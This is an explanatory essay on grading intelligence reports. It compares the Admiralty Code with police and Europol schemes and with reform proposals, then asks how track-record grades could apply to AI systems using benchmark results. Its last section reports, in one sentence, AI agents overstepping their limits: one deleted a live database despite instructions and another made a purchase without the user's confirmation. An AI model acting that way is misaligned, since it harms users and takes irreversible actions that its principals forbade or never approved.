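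The College's guidance does not explain the change. Pangea Research says it was meant to make grading faster and more consistent for patrol officers and others who had to apply the codes under time pressure. That is plausible given the number of reports. West Midlands Police counted 131,190 intelligence reports in 2020–21, excluding those in secure folders, according to its freedom of information reply *Intelligence Submissions (76A/22)*. At about 360 reports a day, saving one minute on each would free nearly 2,200 hours a year. However, Pangea's explanation is unofficial, and shortening the form would not necessarily make grading more consistent.

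### One tip-off under three schemes

Suppose a docker tells a constable that three stolen vans are in a warehouse beside the port. Police have checked ten of his earlier tips to the constable, and nine were right. The table shows the grades that his report and a similar one from an anonymous caller would get under each scheme. The Admiralty ratings use NATO's 2003 definitions.

| What the police have | Admiralty Code | 5x5x5 | 3x5x2 |
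|---|---|---|---|
| The docker heard it from a crane driver. Nothing else supports it, but a gang has hidden vans there before. | B3 | B4 | 1C |
| The docker saw the vans himself. The other evidence is the same. | B3 | B2 | 1A |
| The docker heard it from the crane driver, and a police camera filmed the vans going in. | B1 | B3 | 1B |
| The docker saw the vans, and the camera filmed them too. | B1 | B1 or B2 | 1A |
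| The docker says he saw the vans, but officers have just searched the warehouse and found it empty. | B5 | B5 | 1E |
| An anonymous caller gives only the address. The gang has hidden vans there before. | F3 | E4 | 2D |

The Admiralty Code gives the first two reports the same rating because the number doesn't show whether the docker saw the vans or only heard about them. Both police forms record this difference, which matters to an officer deciding whether to apply for a search warrant. But neither police rating shows that the gang has used the warehouse before.

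The 3x5x2 gives the docker's sighting a 1A whether or not the camera confirms it. Corroboration raises the grade only of second-hand information, from C to B. To show that a first-hand report is corroborated, an officer must say so in the text. Under the 5x5x5, the officer could show this by grading the report "known to be true", although the scheme didn't specify how much evidence that required.

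The rating B3 means quite different things under the two schemes in the table that use it. Under the Admiralty Code it applies to an unconfirmed report, first-hand or not, that fits the gang's habits, while under the 5x5x5 it applies to a rumour that a camera has corroborated.

### How the source knows and how likely the report is

NATO's number grades how well a report fits the other evidence, with labels from true to improbable. The police letter mainly records how the source came to know the information. The College's 2015 guidance says the grade also reflects "other available intelligence", but in the definitions that intelligence is used only to judge whether the information is corroborated or suspected to be false.

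The police approach settles where to record a source's access, which NATO left open. The number reflects the docker's good record, and the letter reflects that he could see the warehouse. If he later passes on gossip about a different port, he keeps his 1 but the report gets a C. Officers should also find it easier to agree on whether he saw the vans than on whether a report is "possibly true", a label that Samet's captains gave probabilities from 0.40 to 0.80.

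A true report of change also gets a better grade under the 3x5x2. Under NATO's definitions, the first report that a gang has moved to a new warehouse may get a 4 because it conflicts with the gang's habits. Under the 3x5x2, it gets an A if the source saw the move, unless the officer has reason to suspect it is false.

The disadvantage is that a report graded 1A can be quite unlikely to be true. The source grade and the first-hand grade give some indication of the likelihood ratio, but the reader still has to supply the prior probability. A very surprising sighting by the docker gets the same 1A as one that police expected.

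Nor do the letters A, B and C run from most to least likely. Suppose an eyewitness says the vans are there 80% of the time when they are and 20% of the time when they aren't. A second man who hears from such an eyewitness passes on the answer correctly 90% of the time. His hearsay then has a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Starting from an even chance, the grades come out like this:

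| Evidence | Grade | Probability that the vans are there |
|---|---|---|
| One eyewitness | A | 0.80 |
| Hearsay, corroborated by a separate eyewitness | B | 0.92 |
| Hearsay alone | C | 0.74 |

The item graded B is the most likely to be true because it rests on two independent reports. The scale's labels describe how the source knows the information, so this isn't a fault in the scale, but a reader who treats A as the best grade would rank these items wrongly.

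The officer must also decide which claim to grade. The College suggests a C for something a member of the public overheard. If a woman on a bus hears a man say he has a gun at home, she knows directly that he said it, but only indirectly that he has the gun. The C applies to the claim that he has the gun. A man talking about his own gun is probably better evidence than a rumour about someone else's, but both would get a C.

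Anonymous reports raise a similar problem. The College says that a D may apply to information from an anonymous source or from Crimestoppers, a charity that takes anonymous tips. But an anonymous caller might describe the inside of the warehouse in convincing detail and say that he is standing in it. A D is reasonable because the officer can't question him, but the grade doesn't record his claim to have seen the vans, so the text of the report should include it.

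Even with a known source, the officer often has only the source's word that he saw something. A habitual liar who says he saw the vans could get 3A if the officer has no particular reason to think this story false. Strictly, a false claim can't be "known directly to the source", because nobody can know something that isn't true. In practice, officers use the A to record how the source says he knows and the 3 to warn readers not to rely on it.

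### Handling codes and what they hide

Code P permits lawful sharing for a policing purpose, and code C permits it with conditions. An officer might give the docker's tip code C with two conditions. Condition A2 would let another force watch the warehouse covertly, but not use the report on its own as evidence or to support an arrest. Condition S2 would require that force to consult the originator before removing identifying details and sending the report to more people.

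Under A1, the recipient may combine the report with other intelligence but not act on it directly. A3 lets the recipient act on it openly. S1 lets the recipient edit the report for a wider audience without supervision. None of these codes rates how likely it is that the vans are there. The College asks officers to weigh the risk of sharing against the risk of not sharing, which may be greater, and to review the conditions so that a report can circulate more widely once an operation ends.

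Some of the rules that protect sources make the grades harder to interpret. Officers record their reasons for a 3 or an E in a separate risk assessment, which must not leave the intelligence unit. Readers outside the unit see that a source is "not reliable" but may not learn whether the reason is dishonesty, incompetence or a faulty camera.

The College also says that the text of a report should not reveal how close the source was to the events. But any reader who sees an A knows that the source had first-hand knowledge. If only the docker and the gang could have seen the vans, the grade alone might identify him. So an intelligence unit that removes his name from the report also needs to consider whether the grade identifies him.

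Officers may split information about one matter into separate reports if a single report would show that only one person could have supplied it. This protects the docker, but a reader who receives three edited reports about the warehouse may take them as independent confirmation. The intelligence unit can prevent this because it holds the source's name or reference number. Before anyone gives a report a B, the unit should check that the supporting report came from someone else, as the College's definition requires.

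### Europol's 4x4 system

Europol, the European Union's police agency, uses four grades for the source and four for the information. Like the 5x5x5, its scheme grades information by whether the source knows it personally and whether other information corroborates it. According to *EU police intelligence handling codes*, a page from the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, a source gets an A if nobody doubts its authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, or if it has always proved reliable. A new source could therefore get an A from Europol, but under the 3x5x2 a source needs both competence and a good record to get a 1.

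Europol's handling codes mostly restrict how information is used. According to Statewatch's *EU law enforcement information exchange guidelines*, H0 limits use to preventing and combating crime, H1 requires the provider's permission to disclose the information in court, H2 requires permission to pass it on, and H3 covers other restrictions.

Statewatch asks what happens to reports with both a poor source grade and the lowest information grade. Its article *Europol*, about an assessment of organised crime that would inform EU priorities from 2013 to 2017, calls them "dodgy data". A low grade can be a good reason to keep a report, because the grade warns later readers, who can match the report with better evidence. But the warning works only if the grade stays with the claim. If an analyst counts fifty rumours about a gang and publishes only the total, readers can't see that all fifty were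 weak. How long police keep the rumours also matters to the people named in them.

### What is known about how officers use the grades

There appears to be no published evaluation of the change from 5x5x5 to 3x5x2, and there appear to be no figures on how often officers choose each grade. Without them, it is unknown whether British police have a default grade like the B2 that dominated the US Army's field exercise.

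Some evidence suggests that officers had trouble with the old handling codes. Reviews of police intelligence units in prisons in England and Wales, carried out between January and April 2012, found that officers regularly failed to share information with prison security staff. Many didn't understand when they could share it, and some had put inappropriate or wrong 5x5x5 handling codes on their reports, which blocked sharing with the prison service. Having only two codes might reduce such errors, though an officer who is unsure may simply choose C and add conditions that are too strict.

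*Building the picture*, a 2015 report by the police inspectorate HMIC, covers how forces in England and Wales collect, record, evaluate and share information. HMIC had promised the review after finding mistakes in how police handled allegations of sexual abuse against the television presenter Jimmy Savile. The report came out too early to judge how well the 3x5x2 worked in practice.

A default grade could easily go unnoticed. Under the College's 2015 guidance, intelligence units were to treat the reporting officer's evaluation as credible unless they saw an obvious discrepancy. The current guidance omits that instruction, and units should now check that the information's provenance is accurate and complete. But with hundreds of reports a day, a unit may have little time to question a plausible 1A.

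An auditor could start by counting grades, but a large share of 1A reports would not prove that officers were careless. The College tells patrol officers to give an A to what they see themselves, so a force that files mostly patrol sightings should have many 1A reports. The auditor would also need to read a sample of the reports and check whether each source had first-hand knowledge.

A force could compare the two forms by asking one group of officers to grade 100 old reports with the 5x5x5 and a similar group to grade the same reports with the 3x5x2. The researchers would have to allow for chance, because two officers who picked source grades at random would agree 20% of the time with five grades and 33% of the time with three. The new form could therefore produce more agreement without better judgement. The researchers should also check which reports proved true. If sources graded "mostly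 reliable" were right much more often than those graded "sometimes reliable", the shorter scale may have removed a distinction that officers could make and readers could use.

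## Proposals to change the NATO scales

Anyone redesigning the Admiralty Code has to decide what readers most need to know. It could be how likely a report is to be true, how the grader reached that view, or whether the source was lying. The main proposals make different choices:

| Proposal | Fault it addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability per report (Samet) | Readers attach very different probabilities to the same label | Readers can't see the reason for the figure | Small early trials of numerical ratings |
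| Guidelines suited to the context (Irwin and Mandel) | One scale has to fit every source and question | Harder to standardise | Support for some parts, but apparently no trial of the whole |
| Fewer levels | Graders leave most of the grades unused | Merges grades that readers can tell apart | Indirect |
| Wording with no switch to negative terms | Estimates drop sharply where the labels turn negative | Weaker warnings about bad sources | Indirect |
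| Added classification by truth and honesty (Icard) | One letter covers liars and honest people who are wrong | Needs facts that usually arrive later | Only a comparison with Icard's own logic |

### One probability for each report

Samet proposed replacing the letter and the number with a single figure, the likelihood that the report is true. The grader would base it on all available information, including the source's record, supporting and conflicting reports, and the time and place. The *Marisol* report might then reach headquarters marked "0.80" instead of "B2".

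The agency would still keep a numerical record of how often each source was right and revise it as evidence came in. It would use the record mainly to manage collection, for example to decide which informant to ask about the next ship. Samet also suggested keeping separate records for different subjects, which would suit an informant who is reliable on sailings but not on cargoes.

If the grader knew only who had sent the report, Samet would use the source's latest record as the probability that the report was true. That works for the kind of claim the source usually makes. But if an informant with a record of 0.83 on routine sailings reported that the *Marisol* was carrying missiles, 0.83 would be far too high.

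Samet argued for dropping the two-part rating because readers rely mostly on the number and because the two ratings are often correlated. The letter still affected the captains' estimates, though, so neither reason shows that it is useless. Samet also found that the captains disagreed widely about what each label meant, which is a better argument for a numerical scale.

When the captains were asked whether a single scale should replace the two, 21 said yes and 16 said no. If a single scale were adopted, 18 wanted it to use both words and numbers, 11 wanted only numbers and 8 wanted only words. The captains voted just after seeing a summary of the group's answers, so they may have been unusually aware of the old scales' faults.

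### Words against numbers

Other studies also found that people disagree about what such labels mean. Icard cites work by Wark in which 90% of participants agreed that "probably" meant about 0.75, but only 53% agreed that "possibly" meant 0.50. In Johnson's 1973 study, officers assigned values from 0 to 0.70 to "improbable", with an average of 0.17.

In Icard's figures from Johnson, the average is also 0.62 for "possible" and 0.51 for "probable", which reverses their order on NATO's scale. Samet's captains rated "probably true" well above "possibly true", at 0.79 against 0.61, so the reversal may be due to the wording, the task or a copying error and is weak evidence that officers confuse the two grades.

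These studies show that people interpret words differently, but they don't directly show that numbers work better. It seems unlikely that much of the spread arose because participants agreed about "possibly" but used numbers differently, since Samet found each captain's numerical answers fairly consistent from one session to the next. Samet argued that a reader who understands basic probability has little room to misread a 0.70 chance of an attack.

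The usual objection to numerical grades is that a figure such as 0.73 implies more precision than any grader could have. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested a version of this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts about world politics. Rounding the forecasts to a few levels that matched common verbal expressions consistently made them less accurate. The forecasters' finer distinctions therefore contained information, although forecasting an election is a different task from grading an informant's report.

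One way to measure the error from rounding is the average squared gap, across reports, between the probability the reader uses and the one the evidence supports. If the supported probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the grader rounds each to the middle of one of *k* equal bands, this average is 1/(12*k*²).

A verbal label adds another kind of error because readers interpret it differently. The captains' values for "possibly true" had a standard deviation of 0.14. Even if their average matched what the grader meant, the average squared difference between a captain's value and the grader's would be 0.14², or about 0.020.

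| Source of error | Average squared gap |
|---|---|
| Rounding to ten bands | 0.001 |
| Rounding to five bands | 0.003 |
| Rounding to three bands | 0.009 |
| Readers' different values for "possibly true" | 0.020 |
| A grader who writes 0.9 for reports that are true 70% of the time | 0.040 |

Rounding to a scale with five numerical bands would lose little information, much less than readers lose when they disagree about what a label means. Steps of ten percentage points would be fine enough for most reports, and analysts would not have to give figures as precise as 0.73.

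Claims about unlikely but serious events need a scale with finer steps. A 1% chance of missiles on a freighter is ten times a 0.1% chance, but both round to zero on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Samet suggested that an odds scale might suit such cases. A grader could then write the 1% chance as 1 to 99 and the 0.1% chance as 1 to 999.

### Graders who are not calibrated

The more serious problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that graders' figures may not match how often reports are true. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting graders to the point where, for example, 70% of the reports they rate 0.70 turn out to be true. If a grader is overconfident, readers who take the figures literally will be overconfident too.

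Verbal ratings have this problem too, but they make it harder to find. If 14 of 20 reports labelled "probably true" prove correct, nobody can say whether the grader was wrong, because the label has no agreed value. If the grader rated all 20 at 0.9, the result is plainly poor, because a calibrated grader would do that badly only about once in 90 such sets. The agency could then show the grader the result, which is the kind of feedback Samet recommended for training. He also thought a computer could prompt graders for the information they needed before they chose a figure.

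Some evidence suggests that intelligence staff can give calibrated probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration. The analysts' errors were mostly due to underconfidence. But these analysts were writing finished assessments and had time to weigh many reports. An officer grading a single conversation has less to go on and often never learns whether the report was true.

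Samet could cite only preliminary work on ratings of single reports. In one study, people who checked the work of photo interpreters used a numerical scale successfully, and in another, experienced analysts accepted one. He wanted extensive laboratory and field trials to compare any new system with the old one before the Army adopted it. No such field comparison appears to have been published.

### Keeping the reason behind the figure

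In Samet's own results, the captains gave A3 and E1 reports almost the same probability, about 0.75, so the two would look alike on a one-number scale. A reader would not see that the A3 depends mainly on a good source and the E1 on outside confirmation.

Suppose headquarters discovers that both sources have been inventing stories. The A3 becomes an E3, which the captains put at 0.40, while the E1 does not change. A reader who had received only "0.75" for each report would not know which one to distrust. The reader also could not safely combine either figure with new evidence, because each already includes the source's record and an unknown starting probability.

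One remedy is to give two probabilities, one from before the report and one from after it. For example, "0.50 before, 0.80 after" means that the report multiplied the odds by 4. If the informant is later discredited, the reader can go back to 0.50 and reassess the claim from there. Two probabilities take as much space as a letter and a number, but the grader has to do more work because he must also estimate the starting probability.

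A single figure also doesn't show whether evidence is balanced or missing. A grader might write 0.50 because two good reports conflict or because nobody knows anything about the ship. In the Admiralty Code, the grades F and 6 show headquarters where it has no information. Samet disliked these grades because he thought they gave graders "an easy way out" of a difficult evaluation. Graders can misuse them in this way, but a numerical scale should still keep a separate mark for a figure that rests only on a base rate.

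Samet's scheme would help protect sources. If an agency has only one excellent source in a port, an A on a report from there may help to identify him. A single number such as 0.80 could reflect a good source, strong confirmation or both. But readers would find it harder to notice when several reports come from the same source, so someone with access to his file would have to check that for them.

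### Guidelines instead of a single scale

In their 2019 article, *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, Irwin and Mandel argue that existing methods of grading sources and information hide the subjectivity of the grader's judgement instead of guiding it. Two graders can write B2 for different reasons, and the standard format makes their ratings look equivalent. Irwin and Mandel propose replacing rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context.

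Such guidelines might tell the grader at the port to ask different questions about each source. The grader would ask how often the camera on the quay misreads a name in fog; whether the informant saw the sailing order himself, and who pays him; and where a copy of the order came from, and whether anyone had examined the original. The Admiralty Code lets a grader consider all this but doesn't require it, and the rating doesn't show whether the grader did.

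Irwin and Mandel recommend that graders give a numerical probability that the information is accurate, that collectors and analysts evaluate it together, and that staff evaluate it again as new information arrives.

Collaboration would help recover the reasons that a grade leaves out, since an analyst could ask the officer why he trusts the informant this time. It could also expose the informant, because more people would learn about him. To reduce that risk, an agency could limit the conversation to the informant's access to information and his track record, or let a colleague who is cleared to know his identity question the officer on the analyst's behalf.

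Evaluating reports more than once would help with true reports of change, and with conflicting reports whose grades depend on which arrived first. But it takes time that an intelligence officer may not have. Staff could save effort by re-evaluating only the reports that a current decision depends on.

Flexibility is harder to reconcile with a common standard. Dozens of countries exchange reports through NATO, and a reader in one needs to understand a rating from another without studying its local guidelines. Readers could do this if every country expressed ratings as numerical probabilities, as long as the guidelines affected only how graders arrived at the numbers. New graders might also do better with a fixed checklist than with advice to consider the context. The evidence that Irwin and Mandel cite supports particular recommendations, but it doesn't show that graders using a full set of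 guidelines would produce better ratings than graders using the Admiralty Code.

The two researchers also contributed a chapter on the faults of current rating standards to the 2020 final report of SAS-114, a NATO research group that studied how to assess and communicate uncertainty in intelligence. The group could advise NATO, but its report did not change doctrine.

### Fewer levels or smoother wording

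A more modest reform would keep the two ratings but reduce the number of grades, as British police did when they cut the source scale to three. The argument for this is that graders don't use all the grades they already have, as the Army's field exercise showed.

Icard suggests that intelligence raters already group the six grades into three. He cites studies which found that people sort expressions of probability into positive and negative ones, including one in which Teigen and Brun tested 24 expressions on 62 American and Norwegian students. Sorting the Admiralty grades the same way would put A, B and C in one group, D and E in another, and F by itself.

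Students' reactions to phrases are not good evidence of how officers grade reports. Samet's captains saw a difference in wording between C and D, but they also distinguished clearly between A, B and C, giving them averages of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.57. If one grade covered all three, readers might take it to mean about 0.72. They would then underestimate an A by 14 percentage points and overestimate a C by 15.

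Fewer grades would also not stop raters from using a default rating. The A1 and B2 reports from the field exercise would all have received the grades "reliable" and "credible", so readers would have known even less about how they differed.

Samet instead wanted to add levels. The captains' averages for neighbouring grades were about 0.175 apart, which he thought left room for finer distinctions, and he cited a 1954 study by Bendig in which a nine-point rating scale conveyed more information than a five-point one. But his evidence concerns what readers can distinguish, and the field exercise suggests that graders are the limiting factor. More levels would help only if graders had enough information to choose between them.

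Rewording the labels would address the largest drop on each scale, which occurs where they turn from positive to negative. "Some chance that she will sail on Friday" and "doubtful that she will sail on Friday" could both describe a probability of 0.30, but the first draws attention to the sailing and the second to the reasons against it. A designer could word every level positively, as right about nine times in ten, seven in ten, five in ten, three in ten or one in ten.

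These labels would be easy to check against a source's file, and they would make the steps between grades even, which verbal labels can't guarantee. But "right about three times in ten" sounds less alarming than "not usually reliable", and it doesn't show why the source is wrong, so a proven liar would need a separate warning. Nobody appears to have compared NATO's labels with a neutral set, although it would be simple to repeat Samet's experiment with half of the officers using each set.

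### Sorting reports by truth and honesty

Icard starts from NATO's rule that reports must separate fact from interpretation. He argues that officers can't follow it using the two ratings alone, because both are interpretations. A 2 is a grader's opinion about whether the report is true, and a B, as Icard reads it, is an opinion about whether the source is honest. He therefore adds a description of the message, based on whether it is true and whether its source is honest. Each has three categories, which gives nine types of message, and he ranks these from best to worst.

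Three of the possible combinations would look like this at the port:

- False message, honest source: the canteen cook repeats a rumour about a Friday sailing that he believes, but the ship leaves on Sunday.
- False message, dishonest source: the harbour master knows that the ship will leave on Sunday and says Friday to mislead the navy.
- True message, dishonest source: a man with a history of inventing stories has for once seen the sailing order, and he sells the correct date.

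This would repair a real weakness in the letter grade, which can be D for both the cook and the harbour master.

A single ranking of the types is less useful because the order can depend on the decision. The liar's true date is better than the cook's honest mistake for deciding about the patrol ship, but the cook may be the better source to rely on next month.

The larger difficulty is timing. On Tuesday nobody at headquarters knows whether the *Marisol* will sail on Friday, so the grader can only guess the type from the same evidence used to assign the letter and the number. Calling that guess a description doesn't make it more objective. After Friday the outcome is known, and the officer may also have learned whether the informant believed what he said. The classification would then be a good way to record the report in the informant's file.

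It also doesn't always separate facts from inferences, which NATO asks for. If an honest informant saw crates of food being loaded onto a ship and correctly inferred that it would sail on Friday, the fact and the inference would belong to the same type.

Icard checked the scheme against the logic he had devised for combining the two ratings. With the grades grouped into threes, the nine types came out in the same order under that logic as in his own ranking. This shows that two parts of his theory agree, but not that officers can assign the types correctly or that readers would make better decisions with them.

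### What NATO has changed

NATO staff were discussing a numerical scale before Samet wrote. Samet cites a letter of 20 February 1970 in which NATO's Assistant Chief of Staff for Intelligence proposed an agenda item for a working party on intelligence procedures. He reports that NATO's military analysts argued that a more quantitative system would work with the paper procedures of the time, suit future automated ones, and be understood equally well across language barriers.

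The last argument is strong for an alliance because the labels behind a code such as B2 need translation, even though the code itself does not, and "probably" in one language may not match its usual equivalent in another. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages understood the verbal probability terms used by the UN's climate panel. Adding numerical ranges to the words brought people's interpretations closer to what the panel meant, and the pattern was similar across languages. This supports the 18 captains who wanted words and numbers together.

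The working party's decision is not publicly known, but the 2003 agreement that Dragos posted still used verbal grades with no probabilities attached.

The 2016 doctrine's new label for a rating of 1 addressed one of Samet's criticisms, intentionally or not. But NATO kept the switch to negative wording on both scales.

The same doctrine already gave percentages for the probability words in finished assessments, so extending them to single reports would have been a fairly small step. Graders would need to say clearly that their figure applied to one report, so that a commander didn't mistake it for the analyst's overall conclusion.

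The SAS-114 report appeared after the 2016 edition but before its successors, which are restricted, so outsiders can't tell whether NATO acted on any of the criticisms. The two-part rating is evidently still in use, since Kelly and colleagues described the Admiralty Code in 2025 as widely used in defence and security.

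## Giving an AI system a track-record grade

Suppose headquarters also has an AI system that reads port records, shipping notices and news reports and answers questions about ships. On Tuesday it says the *Marisol* will sail on Friday. A track-record grade would rate the system's past performance, as the letter does for the informant, and this answer would be judged separately. The grader would have far more checked answers than any informant's file contains, but would first have to decide what the letter describes.

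### What would receive the letter

An informant is the same person from one meeting to the next, but a developer can change any part of an AI product. The central part is the model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce answers. Developers release models in successive versions. Each version works with written instructions, tools such as web search, settings such as how long it may reason, and a harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions.

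The harness alone can change a model's score a great deal. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules. The score compares the player's efficiency with that of humans. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

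Those two scores used different amounts of reasoning as well as different harnesses, so a fair comparison goes along the rows of this table:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching the harness changes the score by 36 points. With the Standard harness, changing only the effort setting could move the score by 45 points.

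OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. It has an interest in higher scores, but the advice is right for people who use those products. ARC Prize also has a good reason for a Standard harness, since identical conditions allow a fair comparison between companies, and it plans to publish both scores with clear labels.

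Without labels, readers can easily compare the wrong figures. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

The reliability letter should therefore apply to the configuration that the analyst at headquarters uses, which means a version of the model with its instructions, tools and settings. Engineers likewise test the lens and software of the camera on the quay together. The drawback is that every change of instructions creates a new source to grade. A practical compromise is to rerun a small set of test questions after a minor change and keep the letter if the results stay the same.

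Some products combine models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a leaderboard for factual accuracy, lists one entry as Claude Fable 5 with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests a second model takes over some requests. A reliability letter for that entry applies to the two models together.

### The case for a single grade

An AI system can be tested on far more questions than an informant has checked reports, so small samples are much less of a problem. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind that leaderboard, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics with short answers that another model can mark. If a system got 90% of them right, the margin of error from chance would be less than one percentage point either way, whereas the port informant's ten checked reports left a range from 59% to 98%.

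A tester can also ask an AI system the same questions again, or ask two systems the same questions on the same day. An informant can't repeat last year's meetings to show whether he would give the same answers. When Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on a sample of models, the overall scores barely changed.

A single grade is also quick to read. An analyst with many questions may not have time to read a page of results for each system, and one letter is enough to show which systems are usually wrong. But a precise average is useful only if the analyst's questions resemble the ones in the test.

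### How an average hides a weak subject

Suppose the system at headquarters correctly answers 95% of questions about large shipping lines, which are common, and 60% of questions about small freighters, which are rare. If a tester asks nine common questions for every rare one, the overall score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. An analyst who relies on that score and asks only about small freighters like the *Marisol* will expect about 8 or 9 wrong answers in every 100, but will get about 40.

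The average can also lead the analyst to choose the wrong system. A competing system that is right on 90% of common questions and 85% of rare ones scores 89.5% overall. It would rank below the first system, although it makes fewer than half as many mistakes about small freighters.

Real systems also differ by subject. In Jackson and colleagues' results from November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. These models are now old, so the rankings matter less than the fact that no model led in every subject.

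*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods, mentions a statistical check for this problem. The tester divides the variation in scores into parts that come from the system, the task and the pairing of the two. If one system is right 90% of the time on sailings and 60% on cargoes, and another has the opposite record, both average 75%. All the difference between them comes from the pairing, and a single letter grade would not show it.

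### Wrong answers and refusals

An informant who says "I don't know" has not made a false report, but many tests of AI systems count only correct answers, so a system that guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance. Jackson and colleagues told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Their index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, and refusals count as zero.

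They also report a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct, rather than among all responses. GPT-5 at its high setting was correct on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 0.81 × 61% = 49% of all questions. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Model, November 2025 | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Correct as a share of correct and wrong |
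|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |

The last column is closest to Samet's definition of source reliability. GPT-5 correctly answered more than twice as many questions as Haiku, but the two models' definite answers were about equally likely to be right.

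Under NATO's 2003 definitions, both would get a D, for a source that is wrong more often than right. That would be unfair as a general grade because Jackson and colleagues selected difficult questions, which lower a system's record just as the ferry's published timetable raised the informant's. Newer models also do better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%, and about 76% of its definite answers were right.

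*KGHaluBench* (2026), another factual test, shows that refusals alone can change a model's letter grade. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but Llama declined more often and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma was wrong on 58.7%. Of the questions each answered, Llama got 56% right and Gemma 40%, so only Gemma would get a D.

A system can also get a good letter grade by refusing too many questions. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. The grade should therefore come with a figure for how often the system answers, so that an analyst can see whether a B belongs to a system that answers nearly everything or one that answers only easy questions.

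### Rephrased questions, repeated runs and longer tasks

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database and then changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each of 165 general tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times, and also tried five rewordings of the instructions.

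They scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds, and averaged the scores across tasks. Suppose two agents succeed 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.6² = 0.36. Both would get the same letter from a single run of the test. An analyst can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second may fail on a task it completed yesterday.

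Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low for all the models, even with randomness set to zero where that setting was available. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The study covered only two sets of tasks and used one harness for each, so gains might be larger on other kinds of work.

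These results are compatible with the steady scores Jackson and colleagues found. If 500 answers out of 6,000 were coin tosses between right and wrong, the number of correct answers would typically vary by only about 11, or 0.2% of the test. The overall score can therefore be stable even when an analyst repeats a question and gets a different answer.

Sensitivity to wording also varied substantially between models. Most performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, but some did worse when a request was reworded. A test with one fixed wording would not reveal this. Two officers who ask "When does the *Marisol* sail?" and "What is her departure date?" could get answers of different quality from a system with a single letter grade.

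Longer tasks can lower accuracy even if each step is as reliable as before. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a ten-step task 90% of the time and a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. In the experiments, some agents became more consistent as the general tasks got harder and others less so, but for most models the cost and amount of work became harder to predict. A reliability letter based on short questions should not be applied to a long investigation.

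### Records that come from tests

Good test results do not guarantee good results in use. Rabanser and colleagues list three agents that did well in internal assessments and then failed in public. Replit's assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Three incidents don't show how often such failures happen, but they show that the tests missed something important. The share of correct answers is also a poor measure of safety, because a letter grade based on it counts a deleted database as one error, the same as a wrong sailing date. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall average, and a grader could likewise record serious failures separately.

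The test may contain mistakes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly and the agents' confidence matched their results better. A grader using all 50 would have marked down some agents for correct answers.

Another risk is that the answers have leaked into a model's training data. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions, so it is possible to check for this. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This is good evidence that leaked answers did not inflate scores much on this test.

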